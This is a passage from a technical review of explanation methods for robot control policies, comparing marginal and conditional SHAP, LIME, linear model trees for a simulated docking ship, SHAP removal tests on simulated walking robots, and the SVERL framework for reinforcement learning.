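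Their experiments add little to this argument. They compared both versions with a "correct" attribution for linear models, which is each coefficient times the input's distance from its mean. Marginal SHAP came closer on simulated data and on smartphone recordings of human movement. But for a linear model, this attribution is the marginal Shapley value, so the comparison favored marginal SHAP by definition.

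The best argument for conditional SHAP is that marginal SHAP evaluates a model on inputs that do not occur. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that training does not control a neural network's output on inputs far from the training data. Marginal SHAP can also give different explanations for two models whose outputs match on every real input, as it does for the controllers with the duplicate sensors. Conditional SHAP gives such models the same explanation. Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage, but it is the main drawback for an engineer who needs to know which controller is safe.

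They tested marginal and conditional SHAP on an outlier detector. Each of the 10,000 data points had 20 features, which were noisy readings of a hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. The detector classified every point correctly, and a correct explanation of an outlier had to rank those five features highest. Conditional SHAP failed far less often than marginal SHAP, which failed in about a quarter of cases with little noise and in two thirds with the most noise.

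Marginal SHAP failed because it created its own outliers. Combining features from a point with hidden value 0 and a point with hidden value 1 produces inconsistent readings, which the detector responds to. Conditional SHAP would therefore be the better way to find which five of a robot's 20 redundant sensors had caused an alarm. Predicting what a controller would do if a sensor failed is a different problem. Frye and colleagues could sample the conditional distribution exactly because they had generated the data, an advantage that robot engineers lack.

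Another of their experiments supports both sides. They trained a network to predict income and then fine-tuned it to stop using a person's sex. The new network gave the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its marginal attribution to sex fell to zero, while the conditional one stayed similar. The marginal attribution correctly reflected that the new network no longer depended on that input. It did not reveal that the predictions could still vary with sex through other inputs, which matters to anyone checking for discrimination.

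Rozenfeld defends marginal SHAP with a different argument. He shows that, for two features, the conditional values are the average of two sets of asymmetric values, one assuming that the first feature causes the second and the other assuming the reverse. In the duplicate-sensor example, these sets are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.5, 0.5). He concludes that conditional SHAP treats correlation as causation. This is a strong objection to reading the conditional values as causal effects, but not to reading them as a measure of the information each input carries.

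He is less convincing when he calls marginal SHAP's impossible inputs a practical problem that one can often fix, at least partly. More data can help where real inputs are rare, but no amount of it will include an arm whose joint angles contradict the position of its hand.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose. Their first example is a loan applicant who wants to understand a model that predicts defaults. When they replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values, the predicted risk fell much more with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. Their second example is a biologist who wants to know which genes affect a drug response. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model.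 The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes that were correlated with those in the model.

Their position is the most useful one for robots, because an engineer may have both kinds of question about the same controller. They also found that changing the model can remove much of the conflict. When they fitted a model to the gene data with a penalty that spreads weight over correlated inputs, marginal SHAP found about as many of the true genes as conditional SHAP had with the sparse model. Fitting this model took seconds, while calculating conditional SHAP took six hours.

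The same remedy works for the duplicate sensors. The controller 0.5a + 0.5b has the smallest sum of squared coefficients of all linear controllers whose command equals the shared reading. With this controller, both versions of SHAP give each sensor 0.5, and the command halves if either sensor drops to 0.

Chen and colleagues also suggest rewriting the inputs as independent quantities, which is riskier. With the mean m and the difference d of the two sensors as inputs, the original command becomes m + 10.5d. SHAP attributes 1 to the mean and 0 to the difference for both versions of the command. The explanations now agree, but neither shows what happens when a sensor fails, because d is zero in every normal reading.

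The dispute over marginal and conditional Shapley values continues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends marginal values for debugging and conditional values for measuring how well a feature predicts the output. Users who don't choose between them often get the software's default, which is marginal in recent releases of Tree-SHAP, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The software package described in *shapr* (2025) offers conditional, asymmetric and causal values, and users must supply a partial causal ordering for the last two.

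The choice of Shapley value version may matter less to the people who read the explanations than to those who design them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions, including marginal and conditional ones, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. None of the versions made the reviewers' decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made the reviewers more confident. The cases were tables of financial and other personal data, so the result may not apply to engineers who can test a suspected cause on the robot.

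## LIME, SHAP and linear model trees applied to a self-docking ship

LIME and KernelSHAP fit a new surrogate for every decision, which can take seconds. An operator watching a ship dock itself may have less time than that to decide whether to intervene. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, including Lekkas, therefore compared both methods with a surrogate they built once, before the ship set off.

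### The docking task

The ship exists only in a simulator modelled on Trondheim harbour. Ella-Lovise Rørvik trained its policy, a neural network with two hidden layers of 400 neurons, for a master's thesis in 2020. Starting up to 400 metres away, the policy has to bring the ship to a fixed spot at the quay, the berthing point, and keep it there. It receives nine observations:

- the forward and sideways distances to the berthing point, measured along the ship's own axes, and the deviation from the desired heading;
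- the forward, sideways and turning speeds;
- the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle;
- whether the ship has touched an obstacle.

The policy returns five commands. Two thrusters at the stern can rotate, and each takes a force from −70 to 100 kilonewtons (kN) and an angle from −90 to 90 degrees. The fifth command sets the force of a bow thruster, which pushes sideways with up to 50 kN in either direction.

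Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) report in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* that heavy penalties for approaching obstacles discouraged the policy from going near the berthing point, because the quay is itself an obstacle. They therefore also rewarded the policy for reducing its distance to that point. The simulation includes no external forces such as wind.

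### One surrogate for all states

A linear model tree is a decision tree with a linear function in each leaf. Its threshold tests divide the observation space into regions, and within a region it predicts each command as

g(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w₈x₈ + c

with separate coefficients for each of the five commands. The tree leaves out the ninth observation, contact with an obstacle, which only serves to penalise the policy and end the episode during training.

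To build the tree, Gjærum and colleagues ran the policy from many starting points and recorded its observations and commands. The algorithm then splits the data repeatedly, each time looking for the observation and threshold that give the smallest squared error when a linear function is fitted to each side. It stops when the tree reaches a set number of leaves, or when no split would both improve the fit and keep enough samples on each side.

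While the policy steers the ship, the tree runs alongside it. The tree finds the leaf for the current observations and gives observation i the attribution

Iᵢ = wᵢxᵢ / Σ |wⱼxⱼ|

for each command, so the sizes of the attributions add up to 1. Because its data come from states that the policy reached, the tree avoids the impossible combinations of readings that LIME and KernelSHAP can create. However, it has no data on states that the policy did not reach.

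### How much computing an explanation takes

*Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas, 2021) applied KernelSHAP, LIME and a linear model tree to a docking policy. According to *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022), only the tree was fast enough to use during docking. For analysis after docking, SHAP was better than LIME, though it may be susceptible to biased predictions.

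The review gives no run times, but one can estimate the computation. One run of the policy network takes 9 × 400 + 400 × 400 + 400 × 5, or about 166,000, multiplications. Nine observations form 2⁹ = 512 combinations of kept and replaced values, and KernelSHAP runs the network on each combination once for every background input. Each run returns all five commands, so the same runs can be used to explain all five.

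| Method | Runs of the policy per decision | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 100 background inputs | 51,200 | 8.5 billion |
| KernelSHAP, 1 background input | 512 | 85 million |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 5,000 | 830 million |
| Changing each of eight observations slightly | 9 | 1.5 million |
| Linear model tree | 0 | 40 |

A processor that performs ten billion multiplications a second would need 0.85 seconds for KernelSHAP with 100 background inputs and 0.08 seconds for LIME. The software's other work adds to these times and can take longer than the multiplications, as it did for LIME in the study of robot grasps.

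The tree is by far the fastest, but speed alone is a weak argument for it. Changing each observation slightly and rerunning the policy takes nine runs and gives the policy's own slopes without a surrogate. KernelSHAP might also be fast enough to use on a ship if it used only a few background inputs, but its attributions would then depend heavily on which inputs were chosen.

### Three attributions for one linear policy

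Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, describe the tree's attributions as similar to those of LIME and SHAP. However, the tree's attributions can differ greatly from theirs, even if the tree reproduces the policy perfectly. Suppose that a policy adds 0.5 kN of thrust for every metre of forward distance to the berthing point, and that this distance averages 100 metres in the background data. The ship has arrived, so the distance is 0.

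- LIME without bins gives the slope, 0.5 kN per metre.
- KernelSHAP gives 0.5 × (0 − 100) = −50 kN, the difference from the average situation.
- The tree's formula gives 0.5 × 0 = 0.

All three numbers are correct, but they would count as a disagreement in a comparison of rankings. The rankings can also be similar. In Carbone's *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees* (2020), a tree's attributions seemed comparable to SHAP's for a path-following policy.

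In one episode, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas found that once the ship had berthed, the tree gave the largest attributions to the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. They consider this correct because the obstacle observations were still changing, while the distances to the berthing point were almost constant. But those distances are also close to zero at the berthing point, so the formula gives them almost no attribution, whatever their coefficients. The policy might still react strongly to them if something pushed the ship a metre away.

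### Fidelity and the size of the tree

According to Gjærum's doctoral thesis, *Machine learning in robotics*, the validity of the explanations depends on how closely the tree resembles the policy. The table shows the mean absolute error of four trees. The last column averages the errors for all five commands, each as a percentage of that command's range.

| Leaves | Order of splits | Error, one stern force | Error, bow force | Average error |
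|---|---|---|---|---|
| 681 | Free | 15.8 kN | 9.1 kN | 8.7% |
| 467 | Free | 11.9 kN | 3.8 kN | 5.7% |
| 100 | Fixed | 4.6 kN | 1.8 kN | 2.3% |
| 312 | Fixed | 3.6 kN | 1.3 kN | 1.8% |

The tree with 681 leaves comes from the first study, which tested it on different episodes, so its errors are not strictly comparable with those of the other three trees. Those three come from the follow-up, where the tree with 100 leaves was far more accurate than the one with 467 because the algorithm built them differently. For the trees with 100 and 312 leaves, it looked for splits first on position and heading, then on the nearest obstacle, and finally on speed. This order matches the logic of a ship's guidance system and cut the time to build a tree of 50 leaves from 171 to 118 seconds.

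In *Model tree methods for explaining deep reinforcement learning agents*, Gjærum, Lekkas and colleagues later compared several ways of building trees and confirmed the benefit of such a hierarchy. They also found that a tree needs to predict several commands together to capture how the commands depend on one another.

With the order fixed, going from 100 to 312 leaves reduced the average error by only about a quarter. This may be because the tree has eight observations to divide. The error of a linear fit to a smooth curve is proportional to the square of the region's width, so halving the width divides the error by four. But halving the width along all eight observations takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many leaves. The error is therefore inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of leaves, which predicts a 25% reduction for these two trees. If the pattern continued, halving the error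 of the 312-leaf tree would take 16 times as many leaves, or about 5,000. Two trees are weak evidence for this trend, and better ways of building trees may reduce the error faster. Green and Sheppard (2024), in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, found that pruning a related type of tree after building it brought its predictions closer to those of the agent it imitated.

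### Jumps at region borders

The tree's coefficients change abruptly when the ship crosses from one region into another. Suppose that the policy's thrust, in kN, is

f(d, u) = d²/10 − 10u

where d is the distance to the berthing point, from 0 to 20 metres, and u is the speed in metres per second. A tree with one split at 10 metres, fitted to evenly spread samples, predicts

d − 10u − 1.7 below 10 metres
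3d − 10u − 21.7 above 10 metres

The ship approaches at 1 m/s. At the border, both functions predict −1.7 kN, so the tree's output does not jump, but its attributions do. Just above 10 metres, distance contributes 30 kN and speed −10 kN, which gives distance 75% of the total. Just below, distance contributes only 10 kN, and its share drops to 50%. The policy behaves the same on both sides, with a slope of 2 kN per metre. With four equal regions instead of two, the share would drop only from 71% to 60% at this border, but the ship would have three borders to cross.

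In the docking studies, the tree's predicted commands sometimes jumped as well. When the attributions shift suddenly, an operator cannot tell from them whether the policy has changed its response or the ship has only crossed a boundary between two of the tree's regions.

The attributions also ignore the tests that led to the leaf. If the ship enters a region because an obstacle is close, but the linear function there does not use the obstacle's distance, that distance receives an attribution of zero. In a leaf that predicts a constant, every observation receives an attribution of zero.

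### A tree too large to read

A tree with 312 leaves contains 312 × 5 × 9 = 14,040 coefficients and constants, less than a tenth of the network's 166,000 parameters. A single decision involves at most 12 tests and 45 numbers, so it is easier to follow than the whole tree. Gjærum and colleagues conclude that all their trees are too big to read as a whole, so the choice between them should depend only on accuracy. This is reasonable, but they claim transparency and speed as the method's two advantages, and trees this big are transparent only for one decision at a time.

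Gjærum and colleagues designed one display for developers, who can study every attribution without time pressure, and a simpler one for seafarers. The simpler display adds up the absolute attributions over the five commands and groups them under distance to the berthing point, speed, obstacle and heading. Adding absolute values hides whether an observation raised or lowered a command. The sum can also mislead when a stern thruster is idle, because the attributions for its angle count as much as those for any other command even though the angle then has no effect on the ship. They had not yet tested either display with its intended users.

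### What the average error hides near the quay

For the tree with 312 leaves, the first stern force has a mean absolute error of 3.6 kN and an error standard deviation of 7.8 kN, more than twice as large. If the errors were normally distributed around zero, the standard deviation would be only about 1.25 times the mean absolute error. The errors are therefore concentrated in a minority of states. For example, a tree that was exact in 79% of states and wrong by 17 kN in the other 21% could produce the same two figures.

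Time spent at the quay can also lower the average error. In the first study, the ship had usually berthed by step 800 and then went through a repeating cycle of states, which the tree predicted well. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas ended each test episode at step 800 so that these states would not distort the result. The follow-up paper does not mention ending episodes early, although they can last 2,500 steps. If the ship spent the last 1,700 steps of a full-length episode at the quay with an average error of 0.5%, an overall error of 1.8% would mean an error of about 4.6% during the approach.

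Rare states barely affect the average error. If 1% of the states involved a fast approach to the quay and the tree was wrong there by 30% of the command's range, this would add only 0.3 percentage points to it. The tree-building algorithm is unlikely to correct such an error, because it minimises the total error and requires a minimum number of samples in each leaf.

Neither study breaks the error down by distance to the quay. In the first, the largest errors usually occurred early in the episode, far from the harbour, which is reassuring. It is less reassuring that the tree with 681 leaves hit an obstacle about 3% more often than the policy did when it steered the ship itself. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas argue that the two behaved very similarly even in those episodes, so the explanations remain useful. But close to a quay, a small difference in thrust can decide whether the ship touches it.

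The follow-up also compared the ship's path under each tree with its path under the policy, from a difficult starting point. According to the text, only the tree with 467 leaves hit the harbour's limits, during the last part of the docking, but the caption lists the runs of all three trees as failures. These trials are harsher than a test of explanations needs to be, because a tree's errors accumulate when it steers the ship but not when it only explains the policy and is given the true state at every step.

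The tree differed most from the policy in episodes where the policy itself failed, the ones an investigator most wants to explain. Gjærum and colleagues suggest using a large difference to raise an alarm. This would be easy because the tree's and the policy's commands are both available at every step, and the display could withhold the attributions whenever the gap is too wide. Comparing the forces on the ship would be better than comparing commands, because an error of 2.5 degrees in the angle of a stern thruster adds 4.4 kN of sideways force at full thrust but none when the thruster is idle. Even a small gap would not show that the tree's slopes match the policy's.

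### Letting the policy complete the explanation

A tree can also help explain a policy without anyone having to trust the tree's own predictions. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) uses a tree to find counterfactuals, which are statements of how the commands would have differed if the state had been different. The method searches the leaves nearest to the current one for a state similar to the present state but with clearly different commands. It then runs the policy on that state and reports the policy's commands instead of the tree's. The counterfactual is therefore true of the policy even where the tree is inaccurate, and errors in the tree can only lead to a less informative choice of state.

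This took 0.036 seconds on average over 250 states for the docking tree, which has 312 leaves, and 0.21 seconds for a 220-leaf tree on the simpler task of balancing a pendulum. The search for the best state within a leaf is the more likely reason the smaller tree took about six times as long. Gjærum and colleagues name the ordering of the leaves as the slowest step, but having fewer leaves to order cannot explain the longer time.

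The main difficulty is that the chosen state may be physically impossible. Some counterfactuals put the pendulum's free end at a point it could not reach. Describing its position by an angle instead of two coordinates solved the problem. Gjærum and colleagues expect impossible states to be much harder to avoid for the ship. Its distances to the berthing point and to the nearest obstacle both depend on where it is in the harbour, so a counterfactual that changes only one of them may describe a position that does not exist.

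## SHAP applied to simulated walking and swimming robots

In 2024, Engelhardt and colleagues measured how much worse six simulated machines performed with an observation hidden, and compared the results with SHAP's attributions. The studies of the robot arm and the docking ship did not include this test. Engelhardt and colleagues also measured how much background data SHAP needs.

In the LunarLander task, the policy fires a lander's main and side engines to set it down in a marked area. The other five robots have to move forwards as fast as possible by applying torques to their joints. Swimmer has a front tip and two motorised joints, Hopper is a single leg with a torso, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two legs each, and Ant has four. All six policies are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning.

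| Task | Observations | Actions | Average return over 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 | 279 ± 29 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 354 ± 2 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 3,660 ± 6 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 4,470 ± 13 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 12,098 ± 107 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | 5,967 ± 810 |

Each task has its own rewards, so the returns are not comparable between tasks.

### How much background data SHAP needs

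Engelhardt and colleagues recorded ten episodes per task, which gave about 1,700 states for the lander and 10,000 for each of the other robots. They reduced these to background sets of 1 to 1,000 inputs, either by drawing states at random or by grouping them with k-means and keeping the centre of each group. With each set, they ran KernelSHAP on the same 1,000 states from other episodes. They measured the error of a smaller set as the root mean squared difference between its attributions and those from 1,000 background inputs.

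The table gives this error in standard deviations of the action, calculated from the curves that Engelhardt and colleagues fitted to their results.

| Task | 5 inputs, random | 5 inputs, clustered | 100 inputs, random | 100 inputs, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.046 | 0.012 |
| Swimmer | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Hopper | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.048 | 0.014 |
| Walker2d | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.048 | 0.019 |
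| HalfCheetah | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Ant | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.030 | 0.017 |

With random sampling, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of background inputs. With clustering, it fell faster in every task except Ant, where it fell at about the same rate but was about half as large.

A linear policy shows where both results come from. Its attribution for observation j is

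φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − bⱼ)

where wⱼ is the policy's coefficient and bⱼ is the average of observation j over the background set. If σⱼ is the standard deviation of observation j, a random set of N inputs typically misses the true average by σⱼ/√N, so the attribution is wrong by wⱼσⱼ/√N. This error is the same in every state, so explaining more states does not average it out. Cluster centres, weighted by the size of their clusters, have exactly the same average as the full data, so for a linear policy they would cause no error at all. A neural network is not linear, which leaves some error even with clustering.

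Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that five background inputs are enough, because the error is then well below the standard deviation of the SHAP values. This criterion is lenient. For the linear policy, that standard deviation is wⱼσⱼ, and the error with five random inputs is 1/√5 of it, or 45%. For Hopper, the error of 0.22 is more than half the average size of the largest attributions, which is about 0.4. Five inputs may show which observations dominate, but they are too few to rank observations with similar attributions. A hundred cluster centres are safer. Finding them takes seconds or minutes, whereas explaining 1,000 states of the larger robots with SHAP took hours, or several seconds per state.

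A small error in this experiment means that more background data would hardly change SHAP's attributions. The attributions may still not match the policy's decision basis, because the reference values come from the same method and share its assumptions. With 1,000 background inputs, KernelSHAP still mixes readings into impossible poses, just as it does with five. The recorded episodes also leave out unusual situations. Hopper's return varied so little that it probably never fell during these episodes, in which case even the reference values don't show how the policy's response changes during a fall.

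### One importance score for several actions

To combine SHAP's separate attributions for each action and state into a single score per observation, Engelhardt and colleagues first average the absolute attributions of observation j for action a over N states:

FI(j, a) = (1/N) Σ |φ(j, a)|

They then divide by the standard deviation of each action, σ(a), and average over all A actions:

FI(j) = (1/A) Σ FI(j, a) / σ(a)

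Suppose an observation has an average absolute attribution of 0.2 for one joint, whose torque has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.08 for another, whose torque has a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing each attribution by the standard deviation gives scores of 0.4 and 0.8, so the observation's importance is their average, 0.6. The division prevents joints with large torques from dominating the score, but it also gives equal weight to any joints that contribute little to the robot's movement.

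The absolute values are necessary because positive and negative attributions cancel over time. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that, under their definition of the attributions, the signed average over the states a policy visits is always zero.

Averaging attributions over time also hides observations that matter only briefly. If an observation has an attribution of 1 in the 2% of states where the robot stumbles and 0.05 in all others, its average importance is about 0.07. An observation with a steady attribution of 0.3 would rank far above it, even if the robot needed the lower-ranked observation to recover from a stumble.

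### Hiding one observation for a whole episode

For the removal test, Engelhardt and colleagues fixed each observation in turn at its average value, ran the policy for 100 episodes each time, and compared the average return with that observation's importance score. This test lets the consequences of each altered action build up, unlike hiding part of a single image.

If importance predicts performance, hiding a more important observation should leave a lower return, and the correlation should be negative.

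| Task | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | −0.909 | −0.98 to −0.57 | 0.826 |
| LunarLander | −0.829 | −0.97 to −0.30 | 0.687 |
| Walker2d | −0.687 | −0.88 to −0.31 | 0.472 |
| Ant | −0.557 | −0.77 to −0.22 | 0.310 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.530 | −0.81 to −0.07 | 0.281 |
| Hopper | −0.036 | −0.62 to 0.58 | 0.001 |

The intervals, calculated with Fisher's formula, are wide because each task's correlation is based on only 8 to 27 observations. Engelhardt and colleagues note that the relationship is clearest in the two simplest tasks, but the intervals overlap too much to show that SHAP's importance scores predict performance better for simple robots.

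Five of the six correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, which is better evidence for SHAP than any of the earlier robot studies provided. The correlations are still too weak to rely on for a single observation. In HalfCheetah, importance accounts for only 28% of the variation in return, and in the more complex tasks, many low-importance observations caused larger losses than high-importance ones.

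### Why Hopper falls

Hiding any one of Hopper's 11 observations reduced its return drastically and by almost the same amount, so there was little variation in return for the importance scores to correlate with.

Engelhardt and colleagues watched recordings of episodes in which hiding an observation that SHAP had rated as having low importance led to a low return. In all of them, either the robot fell over (Ant, for example, landed on its back) or the simulator ended the episode because a reading had left its permitted range. They suggest that SHAP may fail here because it cannot handle interactions between observations, and that such failures are more likely in tasks where a robot can fall and not get up.

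Instability alone could produce this result, without any interaction. Suppose that a hopping robot's torque is

u = p + 20θ

where p is a rhythm signal that alternates between −1 and 1, and θ is the torso's tilt in radians. The controller works well, so the tilt only alternates between −0.005 and 0.005. The average absolute attribution is 1 for the rhythm and 0.1 for the tilt, so the rhythm looks ten times as important. Now fix the tilt reading at its average of 0. Nothing corrects the real tilt any more, and if it doubles every 0.2 seconds, it grows from 0.005 to 0.64 radians (37°) in 1.4 seconds. The robot falls. Without the rhythm signal, it would merely stop hopping.

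The tilt has a small attribution because the controller keeps the tilt small. The attribution correctly reflects how little the tilt changes the torque during normal hopping, but it gives little information about what would happen if the controller stopped correcting the tilt. Any robot that has to balance could have observations with small attributions for the same reason.

Engelhardt and colleagues then checked whether hopping itself requires all 11 observations. They trained new policies from scratch, each with one observation set to zero throughout. None matched the original policy's return, but most reached about 3,000 or more. The exceptions lacked the torso angle, the thigh angle or the angular velocity of the foot. The task can evidently be done fairly well without any one of the other eight observations, although the original policy had learned to depend on them.

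The original policy's importance scores did not predict the retrained policies' returns either (correlation 0.205). Engelhardt and colleagues rightly did not expect them to, because a retrained policy can learn to use other observations. An engineer who wants to know whether a robot would keep working if a sensor failed needs the results of the test on the original policy. The retrained policies are more useful for deciding whether to leave a sensor out of the next design.

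### Swimmer's two kinds of episode

When Engelhardt and colleagues hid most of Swimmer's observations, its return was much the same in every episode. Hiding the angle of the front tip instead produced two groups of episodes, one very successful and one very unsuccessful.

They attribute this to how Swimmer moves. Its rear joint has to swing to the side opposite the front tip. Without the tip's angle, the policy still receives the tip's angular velocity, but this is zero at both ends of the swing, so it doesn't distinguish left from right. The robot swims well if the policy's command suits the side the tip is on, and otherwise stops completely.

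An average return does not show this. If half the episodes reach 340 and the other half 20, the average is 180, although no episode is close to that. The same average could come from a robot that always swims at half speed, which would be a much less serious fault. Plotting each episode's return, as Engelhardt and colleagues did, distinguishes the two cases.

### Hiding several observations together

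Some observations had little effect on the return when hidden alone, but hiding several of them together often caused a complete breakdown. This can happen when observations substitute for one another. For example, if a robot can balance using either its height or its leg angle, an engineer who tested each sensor separately might conclude that neither was needed, but the robot would fall if both were removed.

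Shapley values calculated on the return would credit both observations, even though hiding either one alone does not lower the return. SHAP's usual attributions cannot do this because they divide up the action, not the return.

### Is the average value a fair replacement?

Fixing an observation at its average realistically simulates a sensor stuck at that value. It is a less reliable test of how much the policy depends on the information, because the fixed value may be inconsistent with the other observations.

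In Swimmer, for example, the tip's average angle is about zero if it swings evenly to both sides. When this average replaces the real angle, the policy receives an angle of zero even at the end of a swing, where the angular velocity is also zero. That combination would not occur in normal swimming, because the tip normally passes through zero at speed. The poor episodes may partly result from the policy's response to this unfamiliar input, and not only from the missing angle.

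Beechey and colleagues make two general objections that apply here. First, a policy that never trained with placeholders can't be expected to treat a fixed value as a sign that the observation is missing. Second, nobody can interpret a policy's response to a state that cannot occur. They instead average the policy's actions over the states that match the visible observations, as conditional SHAP does. They prove that, of all policies restricted to those observations, the averaged policy is closest to the original in mean squared error.

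The choice of replacement value can decide whether a robot falls. Suppose a balancing robot's torque is −20θ and its tilt θ is 0.05 radians, so the correct torque is −1. If the tilt is replaced with its average of 0, the torque is 0 and the robot keeps tipping. If it is replaced with an estimate of 0.048 based on the other observations, the torque is −0.96 and the robot recovers. The tilt sensor is essential in the first test and almost redundant in the second. Both results are correct, but the first test measures the effect of a stuck sensor, while the second measures how much the sensor adds to the other observations.

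Engelhardt and colleagues tested only the average, so it is unclear how much of Hopper's collapse depends on this choice. Running the same policy with the hidden observation estimated from the other ten would help show this. If Hopper stayed upright, the contradictory inputs probably caused its falls. If it still fell, the policy probably needs information that the other ten observations lack, or at least a more precise value than the estimate provides.

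SHAP's importance scores come from states that the robot visits while it moves normally. But holding an observation fixed during the test soon puts the robot in states that it would never have reached otherwise, and the scores do not cover them. Recomputing the scores during the first steps of a fall would show whether the policy relies on different observations then.

### Jumps in an attribution over time

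SHAP explains every time step, so one can plot each attribution over an episode. For Swimmer, Engelhardt and colleagues plotted about 70 steps, or two swimming strokes. The sideways velocity of the front tip had a large positive attribution for one of the two joints until about step 10, then a large negative one until about step 25.

They warn against reading such a jump as a change in importance. The attributions must add up to the difference between the action and its average, so their sum jumps whenever the action does. If the torque goes from 1 to −1 around an average of 0 and the velocity's attribution goes from 0.8 to −0.8, the velocity accounts for 80% of the torque both before and after, so its importance has not changed.

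The jump is still informative because something in the observations must have caused it. Suppose the torque is 1 when the velocity is positive and −1 when it is negative. A change in velocity from 0.01 to −0.01 then reverses the torque and the attribution. The velocity is equally important on both sides of zero, but the policy is so sensitive to it near zero that a small measurement error could reverse the torque. To find changes in importance, an engineer could plot each observation's share of the total absolute attribution, which stays constant in this example.

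### Separate explanations for actions, outcomes and predictions

The weak correlations do not necessarily mean that SHAP explained the actions badly. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that Shapley values calculated on a policy explain its decisions but not its performance. They call their framework SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). The 2025 version distinguishes three things to explain, each with its own definition of v(S), the value when only the features in the set S are known:

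- For behaviour, v(S) is the probability of an action, averaged over the states that match the known features. For continuous actions, it is the average action.
- For outcomes, v(S) is the return the agent actually collects if its policy has only the known features in the state being explained and all features everywhere else.
- For predictions, v(S) is an estimate of the return, averaged over the states that match the known features. The agent's behaviour does not change.

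Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that follows road signs. The car loses 1 point for each action and gains 10 for reaching the destination. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, but the route to the left is equally short. The second sign points left and shows 2 miles, and turning right there takes the car off the map and ends the trip. In each case, the sign's direction and its distance receive the same attribution.

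| What the Shapley values explain | Each feature at the first sign | Each feature at the second sign |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn the car takes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Return it collects | 0 | 2.5 |
| Predicted return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The first sign determines which way the car turns, but the return is 8 either way. At the second sign, the correct turn gives a return of 9 and the wrong one gives −1, so a random turn gives 4 on average. Either feature alone is enough to choose correctly, so the two share the difference of 5. The predicted return is 8 at the first sign and 9 at the second, which averages 8.5. Either feature alone identifies the sign, so the two share the difference from this average, which is −0.5 at the first sign and 0.5 at the second.

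Prediction attributions can also miss features that matter. In noughts and crosses, an optimal player always draws against an optimal opponent, so the predicted return is zero in every position. Every square therefore receives a prediction attribution of zero, even when the opponent has two marks in a row and the player must block the third. The outcome attributions highlight those two marks, because a player who couldn't see them might lose by failing to block.

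A feature can make a good action more likely without improving the return to the same degree. In one state of a small grid world, Beechey and colleagues found that the x-coordinate raised the probability of the best move more than the y-coordinate did. The two coordinates still contributed equally to the return, because the x-coordinate also made the worst move more likely.

The 2023 paper also shows how easily a reader can convincingly explain incorrect values. In it, Beechey and colleagues gave a plausible reason why a taxi's y-coordinate contributed more to its performance than its x-coordinate. In 2025, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two values, and that their reasoning had covered only some of the combinations of features.

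### What an outcome explanation would show for Hopper

In SVERL's terms, Engelhardt and colleagues calculated behaviour explanations and compared them with a measure of outcomes. The two need not agree for Hopper, because an observation can have a small effect on the torques and still keep the robot upright, as the tilt does in the example above.

SVERL's outcome explanation for a single state would probably miss this too. It hides the observation only in that state, and a robot with continuous readings almost never visits exactly the same state twice. Hopper would therefore lose the observation for only one time step, which would seldom make it fall. Most of the attributions would be close to zero, even though losing the same observation for a whole episode is disastrous.

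The global version from 2023 is closer to the removal test, because it hides the chosen features in every state. Suppose Hopper's return is 3,660 with all 11 observations and 0 if any of them is missing. Each observation would then have a Shapley value of 3,660/11, or about 333. Like the removal test, and unlike SHAP's importance scores, these values would show that all 11 matter equally. But the values would also be 333 if each observation independently added 333 to the return. Hiding one observation would then reduce the return by only 9% instead of to 0, and only the removal test would show this difference.

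Calculating both would be feasible for Hopper but would take a lot of computation. Its 11 observations form 2¹¹ = 2,048 subsets, so running 100 episodes per subset would take 204,800 in total, compared with 1,100 for the removal test. Ant's 27 observations form about 134 million subsets.

Explaining a prediction of Hopper's return could show which readings make a low return, and therefore a fall, seem likely. This might help an engineer design an alarm, but it would not show which readings keep Hopper upright.

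### Approximating the three explanations

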